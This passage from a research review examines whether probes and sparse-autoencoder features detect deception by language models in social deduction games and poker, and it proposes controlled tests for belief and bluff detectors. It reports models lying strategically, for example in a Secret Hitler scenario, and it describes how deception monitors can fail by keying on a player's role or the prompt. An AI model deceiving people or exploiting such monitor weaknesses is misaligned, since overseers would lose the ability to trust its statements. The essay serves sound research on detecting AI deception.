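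The deception label has a different problem, which is that it is "very correlated" with being an impostor, as Golechha and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge. This is unsurprising, since the judge knows each player's role. In the tests on all actions, 77% of the actions were not speech, so many of the labels concern moves and kills. The sample impostor's response also includes the words "I am an Impostor, and my goal is to eliminate Crewmates", so a simple text search could identify the role.

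To see how much this matters, suppose each of the seven players makes 100 statements. The counts below are invented but follow the paper's finding that crewmates almost never lie and impostors sometimes tell the truth.

| Speaker | False statements | True statements |
|---|---|---|
| Impostors | 150 | 50 |
| Crewmates | 5 | 495 |

Now imagine a detector that ignores what a player says and flags every statement by an impostor. It catches 150 of the 155 false statements, or 96.8%, and wrongly flags 50 of the 545 true ones, or 9.2%. For a detector with only two possible outputs, the AUROC is

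(1 + 0.968 − 0.092) / 2 = 0.94

If the judge also labels 196 of the impostors' statements and two of the crewmates' as deceptive, the same detector has an AUROC of 0.99 for deception. These counts reproduce the published scores, so a probe that detected only the player's role could have scored as well as the real one, though they are not evidence that the real probe worked this way.

A role detector scores so well because AUROC compares every false statement with every true one. In 88% of those pairs, an impostor made the false statement and a crewmate made the true one, so the detector ranks them correctly. In another 9%, impostors made both statements, so the detector does no better than chance. A score for impostors' statements alone would show whether a probe can tell their lies from their true statements, but Golechha and Garriga-Alonso don't report one.

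Other researchers have tried to label deception separately from a player's role. *WOLF* (2025), the Werewolf test that relies on speakers' own reports of honesty, also has the other players label each statement. *Looking Into The Past* (2026) looks for deception in individual Avalon messages because players on both sides may lie, as Merlin might to hide from the Assassin. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) includes games run with Golechha and Garriga-Alonso's software in a large dataset that labels knowing falsehoods rather than roles.

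### Is the probe reading the prompt?

Golechha and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that their probe may detect a player's assigned role rather than deception. They publish the probe's scores for each token of one impostor's text and one crewmate's. The running averages diverge gradually and differ most in the players' reasoning and actions. A probe that reacted only to the word "Impostor" near the start would produce a different pattern. But a language model carries information forward from earlier tokens, so the activations at the end of a speech can still contain the role. The abstract reports AUROCs above 95% even when the researchers tested the probe only on the deceptive statement, without the reasoning. If the model still had the prompt when it processed that statement, leaving out the reasoning would not remove the role.

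The probe also responded to harmless uses of words such as "suspicion", which a crewmate may need in order to accuse someone.

On TruthfulQA, the probes trained on dishonesty failed to separate correct answers from incorrect ones when no instruction came first. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso suggest that a model isn't trying to deceive anyone when a researcher inserts the false answer. When they let Phi-4 continue from such answers, it often gave correct information. For instance, after a false answer that crossed eyes would get stuck, it wrote that they would get tired and sore. So the probes may detect an intention to deceive, or an instruction or role that calls for deception, but apparently not falsehood itself.

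The probe trained on TruthfulQA also did well in Among Us, though its training examples contained no instructions about honesty. This is the paper's best evidence that the probes respond to more than the prompt. But the researchers tested this probe against the same labels, so it too may have succeeded by telling impostors from crewmates.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, examined the problem outside games. They asked three language models factual questions, once as an ordinary assistant and once as a character who denies basic facts, such as a flat-earther. On Llama 3.3 70B, a probe trained on honest and dishonest instructions, much like the RepEng probe, separated the true answers from the false ones with an AUROC of 0.862. The prompt alone gave away which answers were false, however, so the researchers then placed both kinds of answer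 after the character's prompt. The score fell to 0.438, slightly worse than guessing.

The missing clue in the prompt may not explain the whole drop. A model told to play a flat-earther is also disobeying that instruction when it says the Earth is round, and this probe seems to score obedience as honesty. When only the false answers followed a formatting instruction, the probe usually scored them as more honest than the true ones (AUROC 0.170).

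Some other probes' scores barely changed. One probe, trained on truthful and dishonest replies to the same prompts, went from 0.906 to 0.901. This suggests that the weakness comes from training data in which the prompt reveals the label, and that better data can reduce it. The Among Us probe with the published scores of 0.94 and 0.99 was trained on data in which the prompt reveals the label.

### Features labelled "deception"

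Golechha and Garriga-Alonso also tried labelled features from ready-made sparse autoencoders for Llama 3.3 70B, supplied by the interpretability company Goodfire. They picked the features that differed most between the honest and dishonest examples in DishonestQA, then measured how well each one separated impostors from crewmates, which made the player's role the explicit target.

| What the feature's label describes | AUROC |
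|---|---|
| The assistant should promote and embody honesty | 0.967 |
| Acts of deception and dishonesty | 0.851 |
| Discussion of manipulation or fraud | 0.675 |
| Misleading claims in harmful content | 0.638 |
| The assistant explaining that it can't deceive | 0.526 |
| Four other features related to honesty or factual information | 0.500 each |
| Contexts involving deception or questioning truthfulness | 0.182 |

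The last feature carries information, because reversing its output would give an AUROC of 0.818. It was usually more active for crewmates. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso suggest that it responds when someone is analysing deception, as crewmates do when they discuss who might be lying. A researcher who trusted the label would have accused the wrong players. We would expect the four scores of exactly 0.500 if those features were never active in the game.

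The researchers then tried to use features to steer impostors towards honesty. Weak steering had no visible effect, and strong steering made the players incoherent. One steered player said that "HONESTY IS THE BEST POLY" and that it would wait for its first move. The researchers tried several features and strengths by hand, but did not report how often each outcome occurred.

*The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested labelled features on a single lie. Its game is based on Secret Hitler, in which a fascist minority tries to get its secret leader elected by a liberal majority. The model reads an invented transcript of the first five rounds and part of the sixth, in which it is the Fascist Leader and a candidate for president. Two players demand to know whether it is a Liberal or a Fascist. If it wins the election, its side wins the game. Lying in speeches is officially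 illegal, but nobody can check, and the new president can pardon it.

All 38 models in the study lied at least once, but this doesn't show how often each one lied. The number of trials per model ranged from 2 to 30, and a model that lied only 10% of the time would have a 96% chance of lying at least once in 30 trials. The paper reports a rate of 100% for the most advanced models and 20% (two lies in ten trials) for Grok 3. According to a note elsewhere in the paper, only two of Grok's ten trials survive, so its rate is uncertain.

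The scenario also strongly encourages lying. The prompt begins "PLAY THIS GAME RUTHLESSLY TO WIN", and the transcript includes earlier speeches that the researchers wrote for the model, in which it already poses as a trustworthy candidate. The lying wasn't specific to politics, since all six models they tested lied at least once when the researchers changed the teams to Snails and Slugs.

DeLeeuw and colleagues first looked at features from Gemma Scope, a public set of sparse autoencoders for Google's Gemma models. Features with labels such as "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" were inactive during most of the lies. Only one feature, labelled as secrecy in interactions, was reliably active.

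They then used Goodfire's tools to adjust more than 100 deception-related features in Llama 3.3 70B, from −1 to +1. The model, playing the leader of the Slugs, kept claiming to be a Snail. For comparison, they turned down a feature for bananas, which did stop the model from mentioning bananas.

The banana test shows that the tool could change what the model wrote, but suppressing a topic is easier than stopping a lie because it only requires making certain words less likely. The lie "I am a Snail" contains no words about deception, so a feature that responds to discussions of deception could be turned all the way down without affecting it. The result is therefore good evidence that these labels don't identify a control for lying, but it doesn't show that the model has no internal representation of its lie.

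The two studies seem to disagree about whether sparse autoencoders can detect deception, but they asked different questions.

| | Golechha and Garriga-Alonso | DeLeeuw and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model used for detection | Llama 3.3 70B | Gemma 2 |
| How they chose features | By contrasting honest and dishonest examples | By searching for labels about deception |
| What they tested | Whether features separate impostors from crewmates | Whether features are active during a lie |
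| Detection result | Best AUROC of 0.967 | Most of the named features inactive |
| Steering Llama 3.3 70B | No effect, then incoherence | The lie continued |

Both detection results could be correct, because a feature can separate two roles without being active only during lies. The steering results agree, and they come from the same model and the same company's tools. Both studies also give reason to distrust the feature labels, since even in Among Us some of the features with the most promising labels were useless or worked backwards.

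In a second experiment, which used 149 prompts about insider trading, DeLeeuw and colleagues had more success with features selected using data. Patterns of unlabelled features separated responses in which Llama made the trade from those in which it refused. But a model can make an illegal trade without deceiving anyone. In a smaller Llama model with labelled features, those that differed most between the two groups concerned securities regulation, financial transactions and code for executing trades. They may differ only because one group of responses describes a trade. The researchers call their findings preliminary.

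### What impostors actually say

A lie detector is of limited use if players mislead each other without lying. In *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, Milkowski and Weninger (2026) ran 1,100 games of Among Us with copies of Llama 3.2 and used Google's Gemini to classify what they said in meetings. Of the statements Gemini classed as deceptive, 91.2% were equivocation, meaning vague or noncommittal language that misleads. Only 2.2% were falsification, 0.7% concealment, and the rest unclassifiable.

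An impostor who says "I was near Storage earlier, but I didn't really see what happened" may be telling the literal truth. A probe for knowing falsehoods should not flag this sentence, but a probe for deceptive intent should if the speaker is trying to hide a kill. The sentence fits poorly in the two-by-two table because its deceptiveness comes from its vagueness and purpose.

The 91.2% figure depends on how well Gemini recognises equivocation. On a sample of 50 statements, it agreed with human coders 86% of the time, more often than the humans agreed with each other (73%). But a crewmate who saw nothing could also say they were near Storage and didn't see what happened. Equivocation was the most common category for crewmates too, which suggests the classifier was partly detecting vagueness.

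The study's other classification, which labeled 98% of statements as directives, such as suggestions about which room to check, is less reliable. If three runs of the classifier had each labeled 98% of statements as directives, all three would have agreed on at least 94% of statements. They agreed on only 40.9%, so at least one run must have labeled a much smaller share as directives.

Equivocation was more common in games with more ejections. Milkowski and Weninger interpret this as a response to social pressure, but games with more ejections also have more meetings and so more opportunities to be vague. None of the types of deception predicted who won, although Llama 3.2 is a weak model and deceptive speech may matter more for stronger ones. This result is a reason for caution about Deception Elo, a rating that Golechha and Garriga-Alonso calculate from how often a model wins as an impostor.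 Reasoning models had high ratings, but an impostor can also win by choosing good moments to kill.

One study of Mafia uses a player's role as the label for lying. In Mafia, as in Werewolf, a few killers who know each other hide among a larger group that votes to eliminate suspects. In *Hidden in Plain Text*, Kao, Vats and Davis (2026) asked GPT-4-Turbo to find the two mafia members in transcripts of 35 games played by GPT-4o and 28 played by people. They write of the mafia player that "we define its utterances as lies".

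GPT-4-Turbo named at least one mafia member correctly 52.3% of the time in the GPT-4o games and 58.6% in the human games. Kao and colleagues conclude that language models deceive better than people. But the difference of 6.3 percentage points is smaller than its standard error, which is about 7 points even if we treat transcripts of the same game cut off on different days as independent. The messages also differed greatly in length, averaging 110 words for GPT-4o and 6 for people. Even a clear difference in accuracy would show only that GPT-4o's mafia players were harder to identify, which could happen even if they lied no better than people.

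In *Tells of a Lying Machine*, Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to remove some of these confusions. They analysed 5,404 public speeches by 12 language models in 150 games of Chinese Werewolf. Each game has 12 players: four wolves (including a wolf king with an extra power), four ordinary villagers, and four players with special roles, such as the seer, who can check one player's side each night. A seer has inspection results to report and a villager doesn't, so the two speak differently even though they are on the same side.

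For their main comparison, Cui and colleagues kept only the ordinary wolves and ordinary villagers. They counted words from 12 categories and fitted

Y = a + βW + λL + error

where Y is the number of matches per 100 tokens, a is a separate baseline for each language model, W is 1 for a wolf and 0 for a villager, and L is the length of the speech. The coefficient β is the difference that remains between wolves and villagers after adjusting for model and length.

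Wolves used more words expressing certainty (β = 0.074) and more expressing uncertainty (0.072). They referred to other players more (0.147) and used less aggressive language (−0.122). These differences are far too small to identify an individual speaker as a wolf. A coefficient of 0.074 means one extra matching word in about 1,350 tokens, and the platform cuts off each speech at 240 characters.

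Emotional language also seemed to be a cue, but almost entirely because of one word, *tai* ("too"), as in a wolf's complaint that two matching inspection reports were "too much of a coincidence". Removing *tai* reduced the coefficient for emotional language from 0.139 to 0.002.

Three human raters, who didn't know the players' roles, scored 392 of the speeches on scales from 0 to 3. After the same adjustments, wolves scored 0.42 points higher for defending themselves at disproportionate length and 0.32 higher for presenting themselves as trustworthy. The raters found no clear difference in unsupported confidence, even though wolves used more words expressing certainty. Five language models identified a speaker's side from one speech between 60.8% and 70.2% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

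Simple text classifiers did much better. One separated wolves from ordinary villagers with 88.1% accuracy, but the same method separated villagers from the special roles on their own side with 89.8% accuracy, even though those players are all loyal to the same team. Speeches from the same game could appear in both training and test data, which may have raised both figures. A classifier can evidently learn how a role sounds without learning anything about deception, and a probe on activations could do the same.

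Even when the comparison is limited to wolves and villagers, the two roles differ in what they know and want, and Cui and colleagues did not check whether any speech was true. In another experiment, they kept the public conversation fixed and changed only the private instructions. Six models wrote speeches for 200 moments in the games, once as an ordinary villager and once as a wolf told to speak like a villager. The wolf versions contained more words expressing certainty, by an average of 0.164 matches per 100 tokens. But the instructions changed both the speaker's identity and its goal, so the experiment doesn't show which caused the increase.

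## What stands in the way, and how would a sound test be built?

A researcher has to vary a player's purpose, role and cards one at a time to separate the purpose from the other two. She also needs a capable player whose activations she can record, and few are available.

Meta has released Cicero, but an intention to deceive could be spread across its several networks. The developers of Pluribus described its algorithm publicly but withheld the program, partly to protect online poker. Pluribus also has no deep network to probe. For ReBeL, Meta released code for the bluffing game Liar's Dice but not for poker. DeepMind published code for the algorithm that trained DeepNash, but not the trained network. GTO Wizard AI, a superhuman program for two-player hold'em, is proprietary. Anyone can test a player against it through a public interface, but that interface returns only its moves.

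The leading language models are closed in the same way. Sobotka and colleagues used models with public weights because the interfaces to models such as GPT-5 don't provide activations. Only the companies that own these models could run the experiments on them.

### How well language models play

A poor player may have no belief worth reading, so playing strength matters when choosing a model to probe. In *Game Arena*, Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026) had ten language models play two-player hold'em against one another on Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions. Each pair played 20,000 hands, 900,000 in total. The researchers measured winnings per 100 hands in big blinds, the larger of the two forced bets that start each hand.

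GPT-5.2 came first, winning 46.6, and GPT-5 mini came last, losing 94.9. GPT-5 mini accounts for about two thirds of the combined losses, so a high score partly reflects how much a model won from one very weak player. DeepSeek V3.2, the only one of the ten with public weights, came seventh, losing 10.1.

These models faced only each other. In *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026) had language models each play 5,000 hands against GTO Wizard AI. The best, GPT-5.3, lost 16 big blinds per 100 hands after an adjustment for luck. Kimi K2.5, which has public weights, lost 41.4. GPT-4 lost 136.2, more than twice the 64.6 lost by a program that folded at every opportunity. Both tests predate the strongest models of late 2026, which probably play better, given how much the GPT models improved in under three years.

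GPT-5.3 made some basic mistakes, such as misreading its own cards in about 2% of hands, usually by confusing two cards of the same suit with two of different suits. Provost and colleagues also conclude that language models don't seem to think about ranges. For example, GPT-5.3 re-raised before the first shared cards only with its very best hands, so an observant opponent could tell what a re-raise meant. This is good evidence that GPT-5.3 doesn't disguise its own range, but weaker evidence about whether its activations contain an estimate of its opponent's range. *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (2026) reports the related problem that models' actions diverge from their written reasoning.

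GTO Wizard AI doesn't adapt to its opponents, so playing against it can't show whether a model would adapt to a player with unusual habits. The Kaggle games are more useful for that because they ran in sets of 100 hands, during which each model could read the full history, including both players' cards from every finished hand. The models also had very different habits. After an opening raise, Grok 4 re-raised 57% of the time and Gemini 3 Pro only 6%, so a re-raise from Gemini probably meant a much stronger hand. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues released the full records, so researchers could check whether the other models learned to fold more often to Gemini's re-raises than to Grok's. The main results cover winnings and general playing style, not this kind of change.

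Skill in one game is a poor predictor of skill in another. Gemini 3 Pro lost money at poker but had one of the two highest Werewolf ratings in the same study.

A closed model's written reasoning is the nearest thing to a record of why it bluffed. The researcher Imran logged the reasoning of six language models over 53 games of the bluffing game Coup, and all six bluffed at times. In one game, Gemini 2.5 Pro falsely claimed to have the card that blocks an assassination. It wrote that its attacker had only one card left and was unlikely to risk a challenge. A tactical bluffer would have this kind of reason, but the log can't show whether it caused the bluff.

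Small open models are easier to study, but their beliefs may be poor. Kingston and colleagues found that their three models' stated beliefs were, on average, further from the equilibrium belief than they would have been if the models had ignored all the evidence from play. The models' activations might contain better beliefs, as Sobotka and colleagues found for other models, but a researcher can't assume so.

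### The cost of exact answers

To calculate a belief in Texas hold'em, a researcher has to run the opponent on every hand it might have, which is quick with a fast program but expensive with a language model. Provost and colleagues spent $1,915 on 5,000 hands with GPT-5.4. If there are 990 possible hands and the researcher asks the model 20 times what it would do with each, calculating the belief after a single bet would cost about $2,000 at ten cents a decision.

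It is harder to calculate how a player *should* respond, because this depends on all the bets that could follow. Zhuang, Gupta and colleagues (2025) note in *PokerBench* that programs that calculate equilibrium play can be slow and handle only a limited set of situations. Their collection has 11,000 test situations, each with one correct action. They chose hands for which the equilibrium strategy takes one action more than half the time. If the strategy bluffs with a hand a third of the time and otherwise checks, the recorded answer is to check, so a researcher studying bluffs would need the full probabilities.

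Small games avoid this problem. Kuhn poker has 12 information sets, Leduc hold'em has 936, and Liar's Dice with one die per player has 24,576. Kingston and colleagues solved all three almost exactly, but they say their method does not scale to deeper games.

### A proposed test for beliefs

The design below is a proposal based on the methods and arguments covered so far, and none of the experiments includes every step. Kingston and colleagues plan something similar in three stages. They have published the first, which measures play and stated beliefs. They intend to add Sobotka's probes next, and then try to improve the models' play.

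Leduc hold'em is a good size for the test. Kuhn poker has so few situations that a probe could memorise them, while Leduc is still small enough for a computer to calculate the best response to any fixed opponent.

**A sound test should use opponents with fixed strategies.** *StratFormer* shows how to make them. It starts with the equilibrium strategy and shifts the log-odds of particular actions to create players who call, fold or raise too much. For instance, adding 0.7 to the log-odds of a bluff raises its probability from 1/3 to about 1/2. The paper creates 50 opponents for training and 12 for testing. But it changes the strategy only where the equilibrium mixes actions, so none of these opponents bluffs with a hand that the equilibrium strategy always checks. A sound test should include some that do.

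Because the researcher chose the opponents, she can calculate the correct belief after every action, both for the real opponent and across all the possible opponents given the hands played so far. The second calculation is the fairer target early in a session, when the model has seen few hands.

**The test needs a trained player that has been shown to adapt.** Against its 12 test opponents, StratFormer won an average of 0.106 big blinds per hand more than the equilibrium strategy on the same deals. Nearly two thirds of this gain came from one opponent that raised far too often, and StratFormer did worse than equilibrium against four others. It also receives running totals of how often the opponent folds, calls and raises, so a probe could simply read those totals. The player must see only the raw record of earlier hands and learn by playing for chips. AlphaExploitem, which Murgoci and colleagues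 trained by trial and error on Kuhn and Leduc poker, may be a better starting point.

One fixed style might do better than the equilibrium strategy against most of the opponents, so the researcher should also check that the network's play changes when she swaps in another opponent's history.

Kingston and colleagues have a useful rule of withholding a belief score if the model gave the same action and the same belief in situations where the correct belief changed, or if it saw too few different situations to check this. Their checks removed 57 of 180 scores. When they repeated their experiments with slightly more randomness in the models' outputs, the number of cases in which a model's action never responded to the situation fell from 16 to 5 out of 46, so results from a single randomness setting can mislead.

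**A sound test would use opponents the probe was not trained on.** The researcher could train the probe on hands against 30 of the 50 opponents and test it on the other 20. If hands against the same opponent appeared in both sets, the probe could learn to identify the opponent and rely on how often it bluffs. She could then try opponents that neither the network nor the probe had been trained on. If the probe failed only on these, the network's estimates of them might be wrong, which should show in its play. The probe would also need the controls described for trained networks.

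**Change the belief and predict the change in play.** In the second round of Leduc, every bet is 4 chips, but the size of the pot varies. Suppose the pot was P chips before the opponent bet, and p is the probability that the network's hand is better. Ignoring ties and raises, calling is better than folding when

p > 4 / (P + 8)

The threshold is 40% when P is 2 and about 29% when P is 6. If the researcher edits the activations so that the decoded probability is 35%, the network should call in the larger pot and fold in the smaller one. An edit that only increased its tendency to call would raise the calling rate in both pots.

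She should first check that the unedited network's play follows these thresholds. If it doesn't, an edit could fail either because the probe found the wrong direction or because the network can't turn a belief into a good action.

### A proposed test for bluffs

Suppose a network now plays as Ben in Kuhn poker, with a record of many earlier hands against the same Anna. The simplest way to train a bluff detector would be to train a probe to tell his bets with a jack from his bets with a king, which it could do perfectly by reading his card. Adding hands where he checks a jack would rule out that shortcut, but the probe could still succeed by detecting a jack and a bet together.

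Smith and colleagues argue that labelling strategic deception requires knowing what the model would have done in closely related situations. The researcher therefore needs hands in which Ben still bets a jack but has no reason to expect to mislead Anna. One way is to let Anna see his card. A sensible Anna would then call, and Ben would have no reason to bet, so the researcher can make Anna a program that folds every queen, even when it can see the jack.

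In another version, the card stays hidden and Anna calls with every queen, but Ben gets a 1.5-chip bonus for betting. In the table, Anna always calls with a king and otherwise plays her equilibrium strategy.

| Situation | Average result of betting | Average result of checking | Weak-hand detector | Bet detector | Deceptive-intent detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben bets a hidden jack; Anna folds every queen | −0.5 | −1 | High | High | High |
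| Ben bets a hidden king; Anna calls with every queen | 1.5 | 1.17 | Low | High | Low |
| Ben checks a hidden jack; Anna calls with every queen | −2 | −1 | High | Low | Low |
| Ben bets a visible jack; Anna folds every queen anyway | −0.5 | −1 | High | High | Low |
| Ben bets a hidden jack for the bonus; Anna calls with every queen | −0.5 | −1 | High | High | Low |

Betting a jack earns the same amount in the first, fourth and fifth rows, so a probe can't separate them by detecting the bet's profit. With the visible jack, Ben expects Anna to fold but knows that she hasn't misread his hand. A probe that only detects an expected fold would wrongly give a high score in that case.

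The "high" for deceptive intent in the first row assumes that the network passes the changed-opponent test, meaning that it stops betting jacks when Anna will call. If it doesn't, the researcher shouldn't label its bluffs as tactical.

Suppose the network passes and the researcher collects 100 hands of each kind. The scores below are the AUROCs a perfect detector of each property would get if she labeled the hidden-jack bluffs positive and all other hands negative.

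| Hands compared with the bluffs | Weak hand | Bet | Weak hand and bet | Deceptive intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bets with a king | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Bets with a king and checked jacks | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| All four other kinds | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Only the visible jack and the bonus | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The last row is the score to report, because a probe could reach an AUROC of 1.00 on either of the first two comparisons without measuring deception at all.

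A probe trained on all five kinds of hand could still learn the visible card and the bonus as exceptions. The researcher should therefore remove the deception in the test hands in ways that the probe didn't see in training. If the player is a language model, the researcher could train the probe on hands with the card face up and test it on hands where the prompt says that Anna recognises a mark on the back of the card. The test should also include bluffs in which the mark is present but Anna doesn't know what it means. Otherwise, the probe could pass by giving a low score to any prompt that mentions a mark.

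She can then suppress the direction the probe found. If the network uses that direction to represent an expected deception, it should bet hidden jacks less often against the Anna who folds queens. It should keep betting kings, visible jacks that Anna will fold to, and jacks that earn the bonus. If it bets less often in all these cases, the direction probably affects betting in general. If nothing changes, the result is inconclusive.

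### When bluffs are rare

A detector that passes this test could still give mostly false alarms in practice. Suppose 2% of a player's actions are bluffs, and the detector catches 90% of them but also flags 5% of the other actions. In 10,000 actions there would be 200 bluffs, of which it would catch 180. It would also flag 490 of the 9,800 other actions. The share of alarms that are right is

180 / (180 + 490) ≈ 27%

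The share of alarms that are right depends heavily on where the researcher uses the detector. In Kuhn poker, a quarter of Ben's opening bets are bluffs at any equilibrium in which he sometimes opens with a bet. If the detector had the same error rates on those bets, about 86% of its alarms would be right. Its AUROC could be the same in both settings, so the researcher can't tell from AUROC alone whether to act on its alarms.

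Running a second detector on the flagged actions would help if its errors were independent of the first one's. With the same error rates, it would also flag 162 of the 180 bluffs and about 25 of the 490 false alarms, so 87% of the actions flagged by both detectors would be bluffs. But two probes trained on the same activations would probably make many of the same mistakes.

With a single detector, 90% of alarms would be right only if the false-alarm rate fell from 5% to about 0.2%. To be 95% confident of a rate that low, the researcher would need to test the detector on about 1,500 actions that aren't bluffs and get no false alarms. A small game can easily supply that many, but the test actions would have to resemble the ones she plans to monitor. A few thousand easy checks with a queen would be weak evidence of how often the detector wrongly flags a bet with a jack.
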